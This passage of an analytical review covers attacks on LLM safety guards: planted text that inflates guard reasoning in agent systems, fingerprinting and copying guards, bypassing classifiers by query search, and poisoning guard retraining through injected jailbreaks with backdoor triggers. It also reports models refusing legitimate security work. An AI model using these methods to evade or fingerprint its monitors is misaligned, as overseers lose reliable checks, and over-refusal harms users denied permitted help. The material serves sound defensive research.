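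Zhou and colleagues tried these two methods and four others on Claude 3.5 Haiku acting as a guard. None of the six lengthened the guard's analysis by more than 1.2 times, while their own attack lengthened it 27.7 times. They had to partly reconstruct two of the six methods because the original code was not public.

The proposed explanation is that a guard ignores tasks unrelated to its job. A chatbot that finds a puzzle in a document may try to solve it. A guard is prompted to decide whether an action is safe, so it notes that the document contains a puzzle but doesn't try to solve it. The new attack works because it gives the guard more safety analysis to do. This explanation fits the results well, but the comparison covers only one model and one guard prompt, and another guard might be more likely to work on unrelated tasks.

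The numbers in these papers are easy to confuse. *ReasoningBomb* reports an average amplification of about 302 for its shortest prompts, but this is output length divided by prompt length. A short question with a long answer therefore scores highly even if the model always answers at length.

### Peaks and typical delays in four agent systems

Zhou and colleagues also ran the attack against four complete agent systems. They present the four headline figures as peak increases in delay, but two of them are based on token counts rather than time. For two of the systems, typical values are much lower than the headline figures.

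| System | Headline figure | What it measures | Typical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a coding agent | 36× | Tokens, in the worst case | Averages of 5.5×, 11.9× and 25.9×, depending on the type of file |
| LangGraph, several cooperating agents | 148× | Delay of a single check | Average delays of 1.6× to 10.3×, depending on where the text was |
| BrowserGym, a web agent | 131× | Total delay on the worst of ten tasks | Average delay of 27.6× |
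| OSWorld, a desktop agent | 18× | Tokens for one action | Delay of 14.4× for the same action |

In LangGraph, the worst slowdown was a check that took 731 seconds instead of about 5. The attack text was in a message between agents, and checks with the text placed there took 8 times as long as normal on average. If the researchers tested this placement on all 25 of their tasks, that one check accounts for nearly three quarters of the average, and the other 24 took only about twice as long as normal on average. Healthcare tasks used an average of 12.3 times as many tokens as normal, and legal tasks used 1.3 times as many.

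The web agent shopped on a site that the researchers had built, where the planted text was hidden from human visitors. The guard's average time per check rose from 1.3 to 35 seconds. The 131× figure comes from a 15-step checkout task, on which the guard spent about 22 minutes, or 87 seconds per step.

In OpenHands, the agent's own model rates the risk of each action as it proposes it, so the test shows what happens when one model is both agent and guard. Text in a README file, which introduces a software project, had the largest effect because the agent reads the file early and keeps it in its context. The researchers say this text would raise the time spent on safety checks in one task from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. That is almost exactly 138 seconds multiplied by 25.9, the average increase in tokens, so the figure looks calculated rather than timed. The researchers also describe a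 test on 20 tasks, but their results table counts only three for each type of file.

The desktop result is the weakest evidence for the attack. The guard, ShieldAgent, makes three checks of each action and normally writes only about 170 tokens for each. The researchers got longer answers by forcing it to continue past where it would have stopped. An attacker who can only plant text in a file could not do this, and the study's own rules bar the attacker from changing how the operator runs the guard. The researchers acknowledge that the guard's training to answer briefly protects it against planted text alone.

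### Filters, stronger guards and token limits

One possible defence is to filter the text before the guard reads it. Zhou and colleagues tested a widely used classifier for injected instructions, which gave their text a probability below 0.001 of being an injection, compared with 1.0 for well-known examples. Another kind of filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as the nonsense strings that some searches produce. The researchers expect this filter to miss their text too, because the text is fluent and resembles ordinary safety documentation. However, they tested only one classifier and had not trained it on attacks of this kind.

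A more capable guard does not necessarily help either, because it can reason longer under attack. The researchers argue that stronger models write longer loops because they follow the planted scheme more faithfully, but their web test does not support this as a general rule. The same text made GPT-4o-mini 27.6 times slower, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 6.9 times slower, and Qwen3.5-9B, the model on which they had prepared it, 2.8 times slower. The researchers suggest training guards to resist planted schemes, but they did not try this.

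The most obvious defence is to stop the guard after a fixed number of tokens or seconds. ShieldAgent, like many guards that write an analysis, puts its verdict at the end, so a guard that reaches the limit has usually given none. The system must then fail open or fail closed. The researchers tested both on ten shopping tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 |
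| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, fail-open | 6 of 10 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, fail-closed | 3 of 10 |

With so few tasks, a difference of one or two could be chance, so what happened during the tasks is more informative. When the system failed open, the agent completed a purchase in 11 steps, 10 of which went ahead because the guard had run out of time. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions. In a separate test on LangGraph, a guard that ran out of tokens let through malicious content that it would normally have flagged.

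Commercial systems differ in what they do when a safety check is too slow. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Azure AI service, if the content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the response carries an error message. An application that ignores this message would pass on unchecked text. Planted headings would not make the filter write more, though, because it consists of classifiers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action when the safety check times out.

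A limit is more useful for shared guards than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it only changes the way the system fails. With a 20-second limit in the earlier example, the other three agents would each wait 10 seconds instead of 140. If the system fails closed, most of the remaining damage falls on the agent that read the planted text. In the LangGraph test, the output limit was above 82,000 tokens, more than 100 times the length of the ordinary analysis, so it did little to protect the other agents.

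Failing closed still leaves the attacker's text in the poisoned agent's context, so the guard may run out of time on every later action, including harmless ones. Removing the text before trying again would help, as it does with other refusals, but the system first has to work out which text caused the delay.

### What would keep the cost bounded

Suppose a guard makes $k$ calls for each action, each call can write at most $L$ tokens, and the guard normally writes $n$ tokens per action in total. Then the amplification in tokens written cannot exceed

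$$A_{\max}=\frac{kL}{n}$$

In the desktop test, ShieldAgent made 3 calls with a limit of 4,096 tokens each and normally wrote 504 tokens in total, so an attack could amplify its output by a factor of at most about 24. Limiting each call to 300 tokens would reduce this maximum to 1.8. The operator can set the maximum as low as they like, as long as the guard can still reach a sound verdict within the token limit.

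A guard that writes only its verdict avoids the problem of an unfinished analysis. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard for agents in commercial use that writes a single token, either to allow or to block. It accepts at most 4,096 tokens of input, and its developers aim for nine out of ten calls to take less than 100 milliseconds. The system rejects longer inputs, about 2.1% of its traffic, before doing any heavy computation. Planted text could make such a guard read more, but only up to the limit. An attacker could still get an input rejected by making it too long, but this would not delay other agents.

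It is less clear whether such a guard can be accurate enough. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same language model on the same moderation data, once with written reasoning and once with only the verdicts. The two versions had F1 scores of 81.35 and 81.42 out of 100, respectively. A smaller classifier, LeanGuard, scored 82.90 and used roughly a hundredth of the computation of a guard that reasons first. When Na had a reasoning guard write its analysis again, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. This suggests that the verdict was often determined before the guard wrote anything.

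These results are for guards that judge prompts and answers, not an agent's actions. LeanGuard reads at most 512 tokens, while an agent's guard may need to compare an action with a long history of instructions and earlier steps. One-token guards are also still vulnerable to attacks on the verdict, as target rebinding showed on Shieldstral.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides evidence that written reasoning can be useful for agents. Claude Code's guard first gives a one-token answer and writes an analysis only if that answer is to block. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, the first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5%, and the two stages together on 0.4%. But on a set of 52 dangerous actions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. The developers had told the first stage to err on the side of blocking, so the comparison mixes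 the effect of reasoning with that of a stricter instruction. A one-token guard with a different threshold might have done nearly as well.

This design also limits the time most checks take, because actions that pass the first stage never get a written analysis. Checks that reach the second stage have no maximum time unless that stage has its own limit.

### How far the tests represent commercial guards

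Zhou and colleagues used OpenHands because they could not observe the guards in commercial coding agents. They describe Claude Code's guard as part of the agent's own model, as in OpenHands. Anthropic, however, describes a separate classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Text in a web page or README file therefore does not reach the guard directly, though it could still influence what the agent does. Anthropic removed the tool results mainly to protect the guard from injected instructions, but this also removes the attacker's usual way of slowing it. Without the results, the guard sometimes lacks information, such as where the agent got the name of a job it wants to cancel.

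OpenAI's Codex is more similar to the systems in the study. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a separate agent that reviews Codex's actions and sees relevant tool outputs, so planted text could reach it. The reviewer uses a reasoning model at a low reasoning setting, which should keep ordinary analyses short but does not guarantee a limit under attack. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the main agent that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe. The paper says that OpenAI monitors the delay these reviews add, but it does not report a test in which someone deliberately tried to increase it.

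Claude Code and Codex send only some actions to their guards, whereas the guards in much of the study reviewed every action. Claude Code normally reads files and makes most edits inside the project without the guard's review. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, Codex sent 720 of 10,000 actions for review, because the rest stayed within limits that the system enforces without a language model.

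Checking only some actions greatly reduces the total delay an attacker can cause. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each check normally takes 5 seconds, and planted text makes every check take 25 times as long. A guard that checks all 100 actions would take almost three and a half hours. A guard that checks actions at the rate in OpenAI's example would check about 7 and take about 15 minutes, which is still long enough to disrupt the work of someone waiting for the result.

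## Learning which guard is in use and what its rules are

Many of the attacks described so far work best when the attacker can practise on the guard. An attacker who learns that a chatbot uses Llama Guard 3 can download the weights and prepare an attack in private, without sending the chatbot thousands of suspicious messages. The chatbot is still a black box, because its operator may have changed the guard's threshold or retrained it, but most of the problem is now a white-box one. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that knowing which program a service uses to run its model is a first step towards exploiting that program's known flaws.

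An attacker may copy a guard to prepare later attacks or to steal the work that went into its policy, according to *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025).

### Telling a guard's block from the model's refusal

An attacker first needs to know whether there is a guard. Operators can count their guard's blocks exactly, but outsiders have to infer them from the responses they receive.

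*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes two visible signs of a guard: an error in place of an answer, and a preset message repeated word for word. Neither sign proves that a guard is in use. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3 Max returned error codes for sensitive questions about Taiwan, which suggests a filter in front of the model, but the study could not fully separate the effects of such a filter from those of the model's training. Models can also refuse requests without extra safeguards. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, supplied without the safeguards of the public models, still refused some legitimate security research.

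Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, combine several weak signs. They send a system 10 harmless prompts and 30 malicious ones, which they chose to set off a guard without provoking the model into refusing. They then compare the status codes, the wording and the response times. Forty prompts can be enough because a guard's behaviour is so regular. Suppose 8 of 20 replies contain the same fixed sentence, and all 8 are replies to the 10 malicious prompts. If the sentence had nothing to do with the type of prompt, the probability of this would be

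$$\binom{10}{8}\bigg/\binom{20}{8}=\frac{45}{125{,}970}\approx 0.0004$$

The method detected a guard in every guarded system and had no false positives on systems without one. On new prompts, it distinguished guard blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98%. *Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary by Mindgard, the security company that did the work with Lancaster University, adds that status codes and headers alone revealed only 67% of the guards. A language model that read the replies found 86%, but it also reported a guard in 33% of the systems that had none.

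The researchers built the 162 guarded systems themselves by combining nine guards, six ways of reporting a block and three models, so the systems are less varied than 162 independently built ones would be. If there was one unguarded system per model, there were only three, so "no false alarms" means three correct answers and the 33% is a single mistake.

Some real products reveal much more. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) asked Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen 80 politically sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They recorded the traffic between each service and their browser, and found separate filters on the question, the web search and the answer. Some services sent nearly the whole answer to the browser before replacing it with an error message,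 which left a copy of the blocked text on the user's computer. These filters enforce censorship rules rather than a safety policy, but they sit at the same points in the system as a safety guard and reveal information in the same way.

### Identifying one of four guards

An attacker who knows that a guard exists still has to identify it. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method for this, which relies on false alarms specific to each guard. The attacker downloads a candidate guard and prepares harmless questions with added text that this guard wrongly flags and other guards clear. They then send the questions to the chatbot. If it refuses them about as often as the candidate flags them when run alone, the chatbot probably uses that candidate. To check for a guard on the output, the attacker asks the chatbot to repeat the text, so that it reaches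 the output guard as part of an answer.

Let $r_t$ be the share of test questions that the candidate flags by itself, and $r$ the share that the chatbot refuses. The match score is

$$\left(\frac{\min(r,r_t)}{r_t}\right)^2$$

and a score above 0.5 counts as a match. If the guard flags 98% of the questions and the chatbot refuses 90%, the score is 0.84. If the chatbot refuses 20%, the score is 0.04. Because of the square, the chatbot has to refuse at least 71% as often as the guard.

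The four candidate guards were WildGuard and the first three versions of Llama Guard. Yang and colleagues tested for each one on 22 chatbots, 11 built on Llama 3.1 and 11 on GPT-4o. In each group, one chatbot had no guard and the other ten each had a different one. Every answer was correct, for both input and output guards. The answers were also all correct on 36 more systems, which covered every combination of input and output guards.

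Perfect accuracy is less impressive here than it sounds because only one chatbot in each group of 11 used WildGuard, so a test that always answered "no" would have been right 91% of the time. The match scores are better evidence. On the Llama 3.1 chatbots, the input test for WildGuard scored 1.00 with WildGuard and at most 0.05 without it. The output test had a smaller margin because it relies on the chatbot repeating odd text accurately. The test for Llama Guard 2 scored 0.44 on a chatbot that used Llama Guard 3, not far below the cutoff.

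The test questions had to be ones that other guards would clear. When the researchers dropped this requirement from the test for Llama Guard 3, the chatbot with WildGuard refused 86% of the questions, enough for a false match. Identification depends on strings that transfer poorly between guards, which are less useful to someone who wants to cause false alarms.

A test can still identify a guard after further training. The input test for the first Llama Guard scored 1.00 and 0.81 on two Aegis guards, which their developers had made by training Llama Guard on new data. The match identifies the guard's family but not the operator's changes, so an attacker who practised on the original Llama Guard as a surrogate might find that it differs from the target on the very cases that matter. A guard's owners can use the same test to find out whether somebody is using it without permission.

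The method works only for guards that the attacker can download, because preparing the questions requires the guard's parameters. Yang and colleagues left out rule-based filters and general-purpose models used as guards behind an interface, and they say that identifying a fully proprietary guard is harder. If none of the four candidates matches, the chatbot may have a different guard or none. Some guards, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, take a policy or question written by the developer, so an attacker who correctly identified one of them would still not know its rules.

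### What it means to copy a guard

When the guard is proprietary, an attacker can try to train an imitation of it from its responses. Security researchers call this model extraction and judge the result by its fidelity, which *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes as agreement with the target model rather than with the correct answer. For a guard $G$ and a copy $G_s$, one can measure fidelity as the share of test messages on which their verdicts agree:

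$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{messages with } G_s(x)=G(x)}{\text{all test messages}}$$

An attacker wants the copy to make the same mistakes as the original, since those mistakes let harmful text through. An accurate copy won't necessarily do so. Two guards that are each right about 90% of messages can disagree on as many as 20% if they never make mistakes on the same messages.

Yao and colleagues tried to copy the guards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open chat model. They started with public sets of attack prompts, with 3,600 training examples in a jailbreak set and 4,200 in a prompt injection set. Llama answered each prompt, and the commercial chatbot whose guard was being copied graded the answer for safety and quality. Training then rewarded Llama for high grades. After each round, the researchers generated variations of the prompts on which the copy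 and the original differed most, and used them in the next round.

The training signal is therefore a grade that the chatbot writes on request, and not a record of what its guard flagged or cleared. The copy also writes answers rather than verdicts. One of the main tests compared how harmful the answers of copy and original were, with three models as judges: Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and GPT-4o. On the jailbreak set, all three rated every copy as more harmful than its original. The table gives the scores from Llama Guard and GPT-4o, where lower is safer:

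| Chatbot | Original, judged by Llama Guard | Copy, judged by Llama Guard | Original, judged by GPT-4o | Copy, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.390 | 0.520 |

The copy of ChatGPT was eight times as harmful as ChatGPT by Llama Guard's scores. For Qwen3, one of the older extraction methods scored 0.287, slightly better than the new one. The copies came much closer to the originals on the prompt-injection set, where all three were slightly safer by GPT-4o's scores.

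The main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 on a multiple-choice test of values that covers nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. Agreement on such questions is weak evidence that two guards would flag the same messages, and two unrelated chatbots might also give mostly the same answers. Llama's score before the training is needed for comparison.

A third test measured how well the copies could tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. On the jailbreak set, the copy of ChatGPT caught 85% of the malicious prompts, and its other scores imply that it flagged 5% of the harmless ones. The copies of DeepSeek and Qwen3 caught about 74% and 75%, and flagged 6% of the harmless ones. These copies might be usable as guards, but this test doesn't measure how closely they match the originals.

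Yao and colleagues report that the attack cost less than $85 in charges for the commercial chatbot, not counting the computer with four graphics cards on which they trained the copy. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and the original the copy had closed. (Their printed formula inverts this fraction, so a copy that had closed half the gap would score 2.) For ChatGPT on the prompt-injection set, with GPT-4o as the judge, the share closed rose from 0.73 after 120 training steps to 1.0 after 600. The gains were smaller with Llama Guard or ShieldGemma as the judge.

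### A copy of the guard or of the whole chatbot?

This experiment probably did not copy a separate guard. The grades come from the chatbot's language model, so they mostly reflect what that model learned about safety in training. A guard would affect them only by blocking a grading request or altering the reply. Yao and colleagues' argument does not depend on this distinction, because their definition of a guardrail also covers safety behaviour built into the model. If guards are defined as separate components, their result is better described as a partial copy of a chatbot's safety behaviour.

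Training a copy of the guard on the chatbot's refusals would not solve the problem by itself. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the guard WildGuard checked encoded harmful requests before they reached one of two models. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests, and the model refused another 34 to 44. Anyone who recorded every refusal as a guard verdict would have mislabeled more than half of them. The copy would have learned mainly about the model, and text prepared on it might fail against the real guard.

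The mixture is good enough for an attacker who only wants to predict whether a request will get an answer and doesn't need to know which component refuses it. But it is the wrong thing to copy for causing false alarms in a particular guard or stealing a rival's moderation policy.

A cleaner experiment would put a known guard in front of a known model, train a copy of the guard using only outside access, and compare the copy's verdicts with the guard's. An attacker could also sort the refusals with Hackett and Garraghan's method and train only on those that look like guard blocks. With an F1 score near 98%, the method would mislabel few of them.

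### Refusals as clues for defenders

Defenders can learn from refusals as well. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (October 2026) describes how safeguards that keep a model from helping attackers can also point defenders to problems they can act on. The security company calls this guardrail-based vulnerability discovery. For instance, if a model reviewing a program refuses to continue at one function, that function may deserve a closer look. Anyone else who can run the same model on the same code gets the same hint.

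How much a defender can learn from the presence or absence of a refusal depends on the vendor. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested AI agents on mobile apps with known vulnerabilities. Safety refusals occurred in 42.4% of runs with Claude Opus 5 and 25.0% with Claude Opus 4.8, but in none with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.2. A defender would learn nothing from the absence of a refusal with those three models. With Opus 4.8, refusals also varied by task, occurring in 21 of 52 runs that involved writing a malicious app but only 3 of 44 that involved a remote attacker.

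Models also refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. A model may therefore refuse to review code only because a variable's name contains such a word.

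Suppose 5% of a company's files have a serious flaw, and a model refuses to review 40% of the flawed files and 12% of the sound ones. The probability that a refused file has a flaw is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.40}{0.05\times0.40+0.95\times0.12}\approx 0.15$$

The refusal triples the odds or slightly more, which helps in deciding what to inspect first, but about 85% of the refused files are fine. The security company Tenable treats refusals in its customers' AI systems as a "high-fidelity signal" that an incident might be under way, and combines them with data on what users typed and what agents did. Judging by the student competition, a security team's ordinary work would set off many refusal alerts, so it makes sense to combine them with other data.

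### Limits on queries

A cap on the number of messages does little to stop an attacker from identifying a guard, which takes only a few dozen prompts. Copying takes more prompts. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which tests defences against the copying of GPT-4.1's specialist knowledge, considers attackers with 100 to 2,000 queries. Many honest customers also send that many queries.

Caps on queries matter much more when the attacker has to search for a bypass on the live system. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier by observing only whether each message was flagged. This took about 660,000 queries for the first and 800,000 for the second. At 1,000 messages a day per account, 660,000 queries would take one account almost two years but a hundred accounts only a week,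 so the operator has to look for patterns across accounts. The search also produced a great many flags, and Davies and colleagues used accounts exempt from bans. They recommend monitoring traffic in batches, since checks on single messages are unlikely to stop such an attack.

### Coarser feedback and what it costs honest users

An operator can also reveal less with each reply. A safe-or-unsafe verdict carries at most 1 bit. A verdict that gives one of nine categories of harm, or none, carries at most $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits, and a score between 0.00 and 1.00 carries at most $\log_2 101\approx 6.7$. Withholding the score should slow an attacker, but the attack on Constitutional Classifiers succeeded with one bit per query, and hiding the probabilities made no clear difference in Li and colleagues' simpler search.

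Some leaks don't help honest users, and operators can close them with little downside. A service can hold back each part of an answer until the guard has checked it. This adds a short delay, but it would have kept the blocked text off users' computers in the Chinese chatbots. The service can also return the same status code and format whether the guard blocks or the model refuses. The wording and timing would still differ unless the service also varied its messages and delayed its fastest refusals.

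Explanations for refusals are harder to give up, because legitimate users need them. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports that models in the student competition refused 43.8% of requests for help with making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. A student who gets only a vague apology cannot tell whether to rephrase, appeal or use another tool, and loses time during an attack. If the student knew that the word "payload" had caused the refusal, they could rephrase the question, but the same explanation would help an attacker just as much. Users also cannot rely on saying that they are defenders, since alarming vocabulary raised the refusal rate even when they did.

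Vague refusals also cause problems for applications, which have to recognise a block before they can fall back on other checks. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to keep the component, category and score in its logs, give businesses a plain marker that a block occurred, and reserve detailed reasons for customers whose identity it has verified. An attacker who poses as a business can still learn from the plain marker which component to work on.

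Yao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three countermeasures against copying: watching for suspicious sequences of queries, withholding or obscuring the replies to them, and changing the guard's policy over time. Changing the policy would make a copy outdated, but it would also block requests that were previously allowed, making it hard for customers to plan.

Reversing some verdicts at random would be a worse choice. If an otherwise perfect guard reversed 5% of its verdicts, a service that receives 100,000 harmless messages a day would block 5,000 of them. An attacker could send each test message three times and take the majority verdict, which would differ from the guard's original verdict only 0.7% of the time. The guard could prevent this by repeating the same random verdict whenever it sees the same message, but then an honest user whose message was wrongly blocked could not get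 it through by resending it.

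## Corrupting the guard through training data and updates

Nearly all the attacks so far target guards that have already been trained. The exception is the poisoned fine-tuning that made chat models refuse harmless requests. But developers keep updating guards by adding examples of new jailbreaks to their training data, and anyone who can influence those examples can influence what the guard learns.

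### Learning from a handful of jailbreaks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that there will always be new jailbreaks that work and asked how quickly a developer can block each kind after it appears. One example is too little to train on, so they had a language model write 1,000 variations for each jailbreaking strategy. They trained Llama Guard 2 on these together with ordinary user messages, then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. After one example from each strategy, the success rate of further attacks fell by an average of 99.6%, or 93.6% when the attacker had modified the strategy.

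Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the same method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break the company's guards. Training a new classifier on variations of the earlier half of the prompts cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. The false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

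Anthropic looks for new jailbreaks in text that strangers wrote. It monitors its traffic, pays up to $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks, and hires firms to search public forums and black markets.

### The spam-filter precedent

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed what strangers' text can do to a filter that learns from it. Their target, SpamBayes, scores each word by how common it is in spam compared with legitimate mail. If $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers that contain the word $w$, the word's raw score is

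$$P(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

The attacker sends spam emails full of ordinary words. The user correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns that those words are signs of spam. Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and "meeting" appears in 10 spam emails and 100 legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.09. After 101 attack emails containing the word, its score rises to 0.52, and the scores of the other words in those emails rise too.

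Attack emails containing 90,000 common words from online discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they made up 1% of the training set. The 1% is a little misleading because the emails were so long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail.

A narrower attack aimed to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the words in each target email. This changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 target emails.

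### Poisoning a guard through reported jailbreaks

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on the rapid-response method. The attacker can only submit jailbreaks and cannot change labels or the harmless training examples. The jailbreaks have to be genuinely harmful, or the developer would not use them.

The language model that writes the variations is vulnerable because its input includes the submitted jailbreak. A prompt injection inside the jailbreak can make the model write examples of the attacker's choice, which then enter the training set labeled "unsafe". The injection has no effect when the developer tests whether the jailbreak works.

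The researchers rebuilt the method with Llama Guard 4 as the guard and used Google's Gemini models to write examples. They turned 900 jailbreaks into 3,000 unsafe examples and added 3,000 ordinary user messages. Eighteen poisoned jailbreaks produced at most about 60 poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set. The attacker therefore needed to poison 2% of the jailbreaks, twice the headline figure. But a developer responding to a new jailbreak may have only one or two examples of it, as in Peng and colleagues' tests, so each would have much more influence.

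One aim was to cause false alarms on a chosen kind of harmless message. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the guard flagged all multiple-choice questions and 98% of questions about professional law. Across five targeted subjects, it flagged an average of 77.8% of questions, compared with 4.7% in other subjects. Another version of the attack made it flag 98% of harmless messages that mentioned ChatGPT but 19% of those that mentioned Claude. Someone could use this to make a service reject questions about a competitor's product.

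The other aim was to make the guard miss harmful content, which is harder because the attacker can add only examples labelled unsafe. The researchers used a backdoor triggered by an ordinary topic. The topic appears in safe examples but not in similar unsafe ones, so the guard learns to treat it as a sign of safety. The attacker creates this association deliberately, whereas HiddenLayer's EchoGram exploits similar ones that arise by accident.

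With 1% poisoning, the guard missed 87% of 100 harmful requests that included the trigger. A guard trained without poisoned examples missed 6%. On jailbreaks rewritten around the same topic, the poisoned guard missed 55% and the clean guard missed none.

### How hard it is to get poisoned examples in

Submitting a jailbreak requires no special access, and finding one that a developer would want to learn from is not that rare. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran, 339 people got past an earlier version of its guards on the first of eight questions, though only four did so on all eight. But the attacker also has to get enough poisoned jailbreaks into the collection, and their injection has to work on a writing model they may never have seen.

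Huang and colleagues did not attack a company's real training process. They say that Anthropic's safeguards use rapid response, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes it only as one of the methods the company can use to fix jailbreaks.

The attack also depends heavily on the prompt injection. Without it, 1% poisoning caused false alarms on only 6% to 9.5% of messages that named a targeted product. When the researchers replaced the writing model with one that Meta had trained to resist injections, the false alarm rate on law questions fell from 98% to 0%. That test used fixed injections and a single target, and Huang and colleagues expect an adaptive attack to do better.

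### What data review and held-out tests can catch

A developer can have another language model inspect each jailbreak before using it. In Huang and colleagues' test, the inspector missed 10.3% of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 poisoned jailbreaks to get 18 through, and the 157 that were caught would give the developer plenty of warning. For the hardest type of injection to detect, 75 would be enough. Discarding a flagged jailbreak is safer than cleaning it, because when the inspector tried to cut out the injection, it often deleted everything or left parts of the injection behind.

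The developer could also filter out variations that do not belong in a set of jailbreaks, such as a plain question about contract law. Huang and colleagues suggest such a filter but did not test one. It might remove useful examples, because many good jailbreaks are designed to look harmless.

Another approach is to measure how each training example affects the guard. Nelson and colleagues trained small spam filters with and without each suspicious email and rejected emails that made the filter worse. This caught every email in the broad attack and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the narrow attack because that attack changed how the filter handled a future email unlike those in the test set.

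Tests on messages held out of training have the same limitation. In one set of experiments by Huang and colleagues, guards that flagged nearly every message about a chosen product still flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary user messages. A developer who measures false alarms separately for each subject, format and product name would notice such a change immediately. A rise of a few points would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic's update raised false alarms on biology questions by 3.6 points without any poisoning.

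Held-out tests are much less useful against backdoors because the developer doesn't know which trigger to include. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) warns that ordinary evaluations can miss backdoors for this reason. As its title suggests, the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data, so a larger training set may not prevent the attack. The study concerns language models in general, not guards, but it gives developers a good reason to put more effort into screening examples before training than into testing afterwards.

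### When the model changes underneath the guard

A guard can also fail when nobody changes its training data. A linear probe, for example, takes the protected model's activations as input. If the developer replaces that model with a newer version, the activations change, but the probe keeps its old weights and threshold.

Developers often judge a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For $m$ harmful messages with scores $h_i$ and $n$ harmless ones with scores $b_j$, ignoring ties,

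$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } h_i>b_j}{mn}$$

The formula contains no threshold, so it cannot detect that the scores have moved relative to one. Suppose a probe flags messages that score 7 or more, and an update raises or lowers every score by 3:

| | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | False alarms | Harmful messages flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.96 |
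| All scores rise by 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 8, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.96 |
| All scores fall by 3 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.96 |

In all three rows, the harmful message scores higher in 24 of the 25 pairs. The ranking is the same, but the second guard blocks many legitimate users and the third misses most of the harmful messages.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found this problem in real models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to an updated model. Across 18 tests of 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In the test where false alarms fell by more than half,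 the share of harmful prompts flagged dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, and AUROC again barely changed.

Eight of the ten large rises came from the first half of the study, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. Few developers would make such a big change under a working guard. In the second half, which mostly compared successive versions of chat models, three of nine tests showed a large change. The two halves also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference in results. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

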